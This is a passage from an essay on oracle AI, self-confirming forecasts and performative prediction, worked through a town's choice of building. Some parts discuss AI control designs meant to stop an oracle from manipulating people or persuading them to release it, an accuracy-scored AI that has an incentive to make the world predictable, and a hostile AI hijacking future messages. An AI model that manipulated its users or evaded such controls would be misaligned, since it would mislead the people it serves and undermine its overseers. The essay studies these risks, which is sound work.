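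We also can't assume that people would want the same things after reflection. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a huge random pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, would eventually die out. Education can give people concerns they could not have imagined before, and those concerns depend on the education they receive.

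Bostrom has suggested a parliament to deal with disagreement. When Muehlhauser and crazy88 apply the idea to one person, the members are versions of that person extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and they vote and trade with one another. If Vera's parliament had one member for each order that led to a decision, it would be tied at 54 to 54. The members could trade if several decisions were at stake, but with only one building to choose, they have nothing to offer each other. A parliament of the whole town would also need a voting rule, so the residents would face Arrow's theorem again. Choosing the members is difficult too. Muehlhauser and crazy88 warn that if most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane, picking members at random could let insane members decide the vote.

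Stopping when people disagree is a cautious policy for an AI that could remake the world, but in the town it means building nothing, which favours residents who didn't want to spend the money.

### Whether these choices are easier to agree on

The main defence of indirect normativity is that these choices are fewer and less contested than a choice of goals. Yudkowsky tests it by imagining people with goals very different from his own, al-Qaeda programmers who can build a superintelligence but are afraid of making a moral mistake. They consider what advice they would give an atheist American Jew with the same task. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be pointless, because he would refuse. But they might advise him to act on what he and everyone else would want if they knew more and thought faster, which is the same advice Yudkowsky would give them.

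The argument partly works in the town. Someone who wants the clinic can't expect the park's supporters to agree that health matters most, but neither side wants to be wrong about what each project would do. Both sides might therefore agree to be guided by what everyone would choose after learning more.

Even a few choices about how people reflect are a problem, though, if any one of them can decide the result. Suppose most residents would choose the school after a week of questions, the clinic after a year that included time with patients and pupils, and the park if they became the calmer people that many of them wish they were. Once the oracle has announced this, the park's supporters will argue that being calm is important. But if all three kinds of reflection led to the school, nobody would need to choose between them. The oracle can find out whether the result depends on the kind of reflection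 by varying the conditions.

Yudkowsky's example has a similar weakness. His terrorists accept the proposal partly because they expect that people who think for long enough will become Muslims, and they ask for enough extrapolation to overcome any resistance that comes from muddled thinking. If the design let someone inspect the outcome in advance, Yudkowsky would not want the terrorists to learn that everyone ended up an atheist, because they might interfere. If the agreement lasts only while both sides expect to win, it is little evidence that either side thinks the procedure is fair.

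Some people may also reject the idea of deferring to what they would want after reflection. If the oracle predicts that a devout resident would lose her faith after three years of hearing every argument, she may take this as a good reason to avoid the arguments. Counting only her later verdict would decide the matter against her. Yudkowsky's reply to people who want one morality to prevail is that extrapolating what people would want would lead to it anyway, if any open-minded person would have to accept their reasoning. That won't satisfy her, because she thinks fidelity matters more than that sort of open-mindedness.

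### Why an oracle would need askers

Yudkowsky raised a different problem in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). If an oracle knows what people should ask it, its builders could skip the questions and let it act directly on its knowledge of what should happen. He also argued that any oracle that could answer "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" would be as hard to build as an AI that shared human values.

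An oracle with no standard of its own can predict what people would ask after a year's reflection, since that is a fact about them, but it can't tell them what they should ask. It has no reason to act on the prediction, because it doesn't want anything. The residents decide whether to treat their later verdict as a guide. This answers the challenge for the imaginary oracle, but less fully for a real machine. *Dreams of Friendliness* argues that a real question-answering AI would need goals to decide how to think and what to find out. Unless it cared about the consequences of its answers as people do, it would have no reason to warn them that a plan would destroy something they value.

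Bostrom had suggested a use for askers three years earlier, in his 2005 mailing list post, while discussing the "Last Judge". This was a person in Yudkowsky's 2004 essay who might review the outcome of the extrapolation and approve or reject it before the AI acted. Yudkowsky saw that this would be hard. An American of 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have been horrified by marriages between black and white people, so a judge's horror may be a sign of moral progress rather than a mistake.

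Bostrom replied that people could consult an oracle without putting themselves in that position. They could ask for a cancer drug, or for advice on making the next step in AI development safer. If they were worried about the Last Judge's problem, they could ask for advice on that too. He also thought it might be easier to persuade people to ask a few wise questions than to persuade them to build a friendly AI that would transform the world.

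Treating the oracle's answers as advice lets the askers take it a little at a time and stop when they have doubts. A resident who learns that she would favour the school after a year's thought can ask what would change her mind, and can still vote for the clinic. This is less reassuring when a decision is hard to reverse. Once the town has spent its money on a school, it can't get the money back, even if the oracle's answer was only advice.

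Yudkowsky took the idea of an oracle more seriously than his challenge suggests. In the comments on *Dreams of Friendliness*, he said that he re-examined it every year or so because Bostrom thought it might be important. But he thought an oracle's builders would still have to do all the theoretical work needed for a friendly AI, including giving it an understanding of "should".

### Messages from a later self

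Several entries in the 2019 *Contest* for questions to an oracle AI rely on judgments people would make later. One entrant would promise that, if the oracle stayed silent for a week, they would write their earlier self the most useful message they could. The oracle would have to predict that message, which might contain lottery numbers, scientific papers or the locations of disasters. Another entrant would ask what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and then do it. A third would carry out whichever action the oracle chose from a list, and later score the oracle by how highly a group of judges rated the consequences.

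None of these entrants has to define "useful" or "good" beforehand, because people will apply their own standards later. The asker still has to choose those people and decide when to consult them. A year after the school opened, residents might judge it mainly by its cost, and after fifteen years by the pupils it had taught.

The entrant who proposed sending a message to an earlier self warned against relaying such messages back from further in the future. If a hostile AI eventually took over, it could hijack the chain and influence the present. Later comments in the *Contest* thread raised the same worry about single messages, since a hostile AI that took over during the week might write the message. An entrant who proposed predicting newspaper articles pointed out that the oracle would miss any disaster severe enough to disable it or the system that checked its predictions. A forecast without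 disasters could therefore give people a false sense of security.

The residents' oracle knows everything, so it would not miss a disaster. A more ordinary problem is that people get used to what they have. Suppose the residents ask what message the town would send back ten years after building each project. 70 people would say they were glad the town had built the clinic, 72 the school, and 69 the park. Each project would attract people who wanted it, and many of the others would come to like it, so these figures are little help in choosing between the projects.

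The complaints might be more useful. Ten years on, the clinic's users might report that the town never managed to keep a second doctor. Parents might report that filling in the mine used up the money for the school library, and park users might report that half the park was under water every spring. A resident can use these complaints today without caring which project those later residents would recommend.

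## When the answer changes what people do or want

The town can prevent some of the complaints the oracle predicts if it hears about them in time. For example, parents who learn that filling in the mine would use up the money for the school library can set that money aside first. Other predictions are self-confirming, meaning they come true only because people hear them and react. A question can have several self-confirming answers, and an oracle that picks one helps decide what happens, even if the question contains no value words.

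### Three accurate forecasts

Suppose the town will build the clinic if more than half of its 100 residents vote for it next month. The residents ask the oracle what share will vote for it, and everyone will hear the answer before voting. Twenty residents will vote for the clinic whatever they hear, and another 20 will vote against it. The other 60 like to side with the majority, and each will vote for the clinic if the forecast is above their own threshold. These thresholds are spread evenly from 40% to 60%, with three residents for each percentage point.

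If the forecast is *p*, actual support is therefore 0.2 when *p* is below 0.4 and 0.8 when *p* is above 0.6. In between, it is 0.2 + 3(*p* − 0.4), or 3*p* − 1.

| Forecast the residents hear | Actual support |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 |

The forecasts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are self-confirming. There are no others, because a forecast in the middle range is accurate only if *p* = 3*p* − 1, which gives *p* = 0.5. Any of the three would be accurate, but the town gets its clinic only if the oracle announces 0.8.

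Truthfulness doesn't determine which forecast to give, so the oracle needs another rule, and that rule helps decide the town's future. The oracle could choose the self-confirming forecast closest to the support the clinic would have had if nobody had heard a forecast. If that was 36 residents, it would announce 0.5, and if it was 34, it would announce 0.2. A difference of two supporters would then change the result by 30 votes. Drawing lots would give the clinic a one-in-three chance, and always choosing the lowest number would give it none. If the asker doesn't supply a rule, the outcome may depend on something as trivial as the order in which the oracle considers the numbers.

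Real voters do react to polls, though probably less sharply than these residents. *Public opinion polls self fulfilling prophecies* describes the bandwagon effect, in which people adopt the opinion a poll shows to be most popular. Others move towards the losing side, an underdog effect. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, attribute the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to concerns about fairness. They note that researchers disagree about how strong both effects are.

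### Why an accurate forecast usually exists

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people could react to a public forecast in ways that made it false. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts, proved that a public forecast can still be accurate when people react to it.

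Suppose farmers plant more grain when they expect a high price, and the extra grain lowers the price. Suppose also that if the oracle forecasts *P* pounds a sack, the actual price will be 12 − *P*/2 pounds. A forecast of £10 leads to a price of £7, and a forecast of £6 leads to a price of £9. The farmers' response makes both forecasts wrong, but a forecast of £8 leads to a price of £8.

The general proof assumes that the outcome stays within fixed limits and depends continuously on the forecast, so a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. For example, if the forecast is of a share between 0 and 1, the outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. Because the outcome doesn't jump, it must equal the forecast at some value from 0 to 1. Simon, as well as Grunberg and Modigliani, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this result to several quantities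 at once.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that human forecasters may never find the accurate forecast, because they would have to know exactly how people will react to it. That includes how much people will believe it, since the accurate forecast is different for each level of belief. An oracle would know both how people will react and how much they will believe the forecast.

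The theorem shows that there is at least one accurate forecast, but there may be more. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw theirs. Given the reaction the paper assumes, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-confirming, though the bank would presumably care a great deal which one the newspaper printed.

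Oesterheld and colleagues also show that there is a single accurate forecast if any change in the forecast changes the outcome by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of that change. If support for the clinic were 0.3 + 0.4*p*, raising the forecast by ten points would raise support by only four. Two different forecasts could not both be accurate, because their outcomes would be closer together than the forecasts. The only accurate forecast would be 0.5. The residents in the main example break this condition because, in the middle range, each extra point in the forecast adds three votes.

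Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most people to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers trying to avoid a traffic jam are hermits, and customers in a bank run are trackers. In a group with many hermits, a correct public forecast is possible if a correct private one is. When nearly everyone is a tracker, a correct public forecast may be possible even if a correct private one isn't, as long as people fully believe it. Sixty of the town's residents are trackers and everybody believes the oracle, so its influence is greatest where its forecasts can most easily come true because people act on them.

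### When no forecast is accurate

The proof fails if people's reactions jump. Suppose that, whatever the oracle predicts, 49 residents will vote for the clinic and 50 against it. The last resident, Otto, enjoys proving forecasters wrong. If the oracle predicts 50 votes for the clinic, Otto will vote against it and there will be 49. If it predicts 49, he will vote for the clinic and there will be 50. The oracle can still truthfully say that no number it could announce would be accurate. Otto can't make that false, because it describes how he would react to each number.

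Even without people like Otto, an accurate forecast may not exist. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that forecasters can get around such jumps by choosing forecasts at random, if their forecasts only need to match the outcomes on average. Suppose an event's actual probability is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is accurate. But announcing 50% half the time and 50.2% the other half produces probabilities of 51% and 49.2% respectively, so the forecasts and the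 outcomes both average 50.1%.

An oracle that always tells the truth could not use this method, because each announcement would be off by a point. Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can be almost useless. A forecast near 50% gives very little information about whether the event will happen, and its average squared error is about 0.25. Forecasting 0% or 100% would reduce the error to 0.01. But a forecast of 0% would nearly always prevent the event and a forecast of 100% would nearly always cause it, so choosing between these two equally accurate forecasts means choosing what happens.

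Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij suggest a better solution when people react by taking an identifiable action, in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). In their simplified example, a government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid cases is above one half. Distancing keeps cases low, and without it there are many, so no forecast is accurate. The forecaster can instead say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it, which stays true whatever the government does.

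This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and if nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. The town could ask how long people would wait for a doctor if it built the clinic, and how long if it didn't. The method helps less with the vote, because the residents' reaction to the forecast is the outcome they want to predict.

### Machines that learn from their own effects

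Machine-learning researchers call a forecast that affects what it predicts "performative". For example, a bank may charge customers more interest because its model predicts that they won't repay their loans, and the higher payments then make them less likely to repay. The effect can also be deliberate. Some US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them, and when the help works, the prediction is wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces machine-learning research on the problem to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and others.

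The 2020 framework distinguishes two aims. Let θ be a model and D(θ) the data that results once people start using the model. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average error on data D.

- A model θ* is *stable* if no other model has a lower error on the data that θ* produces: θ* minimises Risk(θ, D(θ*)).
- A model is *optimal* if it has the lowest error on the data that it produces itself: it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)).

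In general, neither property implies the other. In the town, all three self-confirming forecasts are stable. But if the forecaster's score is the average squared error in predicting each resident's vote, forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 have an error of 0.16, while 0.5 has an error of 0.25, so only the first two are optimal. A machine designed to minimize this error would avoid an even split because a lopsided vote is easier to predict. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises this as a danger, since an AI judged on accuracy has an incentive to make the world more predictable.

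Rewarding accuracy may not even produce an honest forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues studied scoring rules that make honesty the best policy when forecasts don't affect events. They proved that, for any such rule, there are cases where the forecast affects the outcome and a false forecast earns a higher expected score than the only self-confirming one. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. For questions with two possible outcomes, they found ways to make the error as small as they liked if the forecast has limited influence. They proved that this can't be done in general for questions with three or more outcomes, such as whether the town will choose the clinic, the school or the park.

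These results don't apply to the imaginary oracle, which has no score to maximise, but they matter for companies whose forecasts affect many people. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) discusses "performative power", which lets firms use predictions to steer people towards more profitable outcomes. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that institutions should respond to performativity by staying continuously involved, rather than by searching for an equilibrium. The clinic forecast lends some support to this view, because it has three equilibria and someone still has to choose between them.

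### Answers that change preferences

An answer can change what people want as well as how they vote. Vera came to favour the clinic or the school depending on the order in which she heard the facts. If the oracle told her at the start that she preferred the clinic, she might well believe it and interpret everything she heard afterwards accordingly. The same could happen if it told her she preferred the school, so either answer could become true because she heard it.

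Suppose 52 residents prefer the clinic and 48 prefer the school. When they hear this, five clinic supporters feel sorry for the disappointed parents and change sides, so the school leads by 53 to 47. The question "Which do we prefer?" could refer to preferences before or after the residents hear the answer. The oracle also can't simply announce the later figures, because residents who heard that the school was ahead would have no reason to feel sorry for the parents or change sides. The oracle's wording may also affect what residents prefer, as with framing effects.

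The asker can remove the ambiguity by adding "before we hear your answer", but this gives priority to the earlier preferences, which isn't always what people would want. When Ben switches from the clinic to the park because he learns that the clinic won't have a dentist, his later preference seems the better guide. The case for the town following a later preference is less clear when someone switches out of pity or to join the majority.

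In a discussion on LessWrong, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested a way to allow changes like Ben's and prevent the others. An oracle AI would make people's beliefs about a question as accurate as possible while leaving their values unchanged, or nearly so. Designers would then judge an answer by whether people end up believing the truth. If they judge it only by strict accuracy, the AI can give an incomprehensible answer, such as the positions of atoms, and if they judge it by how people react, the AI may learn to manipulate those people.

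Armstrong thought the idea was a reason to suspect that beliefs and values would be hard to separate. One commenter tried to separate them by defining beliefs as a person's map of the world and values as what the person wants the world to be like. Another doubted that values exist, if "values" means a function in the brain that gives every state of the world a number. Someone agreed in reply that the brain contains no such function, but pointed out that many preferences are quite stable from day to day. A third commenter thought the harder question was whether values are stable.

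The distinction works for Ben, who was wrong only about the clinic, but less well for the women in Andhra Pradesh who came to resent their lack of clean water. They may have learned that their lives could be better, or come to care more about their own health. Probably both happened, and an oracle that had to keep their values fixed might have had to leave them as they were.

Even a clear distinction would not settle what the oracle should say. Vera ends up with the same five true beliefs, and arguably the same values, whichever order she hears the facts in, but the order changes which projects she supports. An oracle could follow Armstrong's rule and still decide her vote by choosing which fact to tell her first.

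### Asking what would happen if nobody heard

The residents can avoid self-confirming answers by asking a counterfactual question: "How many of us would vote for the clinic if nobody heard your answer?" The answer can't affect the vote it describes, so only one reply is correct, and the oracle doesn't need a rule for choosing between answers.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed a machine with an incentive to answer such questions correctly. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the machine's answer from everyone. An automatic process then compares the answer with what happens and rewards the machine for accuracy. The rest of the time, the machine shuts down without a reward before people read the answer. It therefore gains nothing by manipulating its readers, and does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

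They tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company made its normal profit. If people saw it, the company made 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network learned to predict the hidden cases almost perfectly, but its errors in the public cases never disappeared. For example, when it correctly predicted a normal profit of 6, publishing the prediction raised the actual profit to 7.8. An accurate public forecast would have been 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5.

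The town would have the same problem. Suppose 45 residents would vote for the clinic if the oracle told them nothing. If the oracle reports that number and people treat it as an ordinary forecast, only 35 will. The answer is true, but it's about a world "that we don't inhabit", as the *Contest* page puts it. The residents could seal the answer until after the vote, but then it couldn't help them decide.

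The question also doesn't specify what people would do instead of listening to the oracle. They might read a newspaper poll, which could influence the vote just as much. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against a similar mistake, in which people who can't see the first machine's answer ask a second machine the same question. The first machine might then predict how they would react to the second one's answer.

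A real machine is also limited to questions whose hidden answers the automatic process can check. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people try the treatment when the answer stays hidden. If the town wanted such a machine to predict how well the clinic would run, the town would have to be willing to build the clinic without seeing the prediction.

### Limiting the answers or asking for all of them

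Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design lets the machine choose only from a short list of answers. If the answers are harmless, this may well achieve their aim of stopping the machine from talking people into releasing it, but the answers can still be self-confirming. Suppose the oracle could say only "yes" or "no" to "Will the clinic win?" Residents might react to "yes" as they would to a forecast of 0.8, and to "no" as they would to 0.2. Either answer would then be true, so the oracle's choice of word could decide whether the town built a clinic. Giving the oracle a list with only one self-confirming forecast would shift that choice to whoever wrote the list.

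The design works best for questions whose correct answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it, such as which of three sites has a mine under it. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions are those where the machine can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

The residents could instead ask for every self-confirming forecast and choose among them openly. The oracle would list 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with the result of the vote in each case. This takes the choice away from the oracle, but choosing which forecast to announce amounts to choosing whether to build the clinic, so the residents would be back to their original argument. If everyone copied the forecast, every number would be self-confirming and the list would be endless.

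Reading the list may also change how people react. The three forecasts are self-confirming among residents who hear just one number and take it as news. Someone who sides with the majority may stop after learning that the majority depends on which number the town announces. So the residents would need to ask which forecasts would still be self-confirming after everyone had read the list, and there might be only one.

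Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using a forecaster only where exactly one answer is self-confirming and that answer is desirable. The oracle can check whether there is only one, but the residents have to judge whether it is desirable. If there are several self-confirming answers, the residents can ask the oracle why. In this case, it would answer that 60 residents are waiting to see what everyone else does. The town could ask those residents what they want from a clinic before anyone announces a number.
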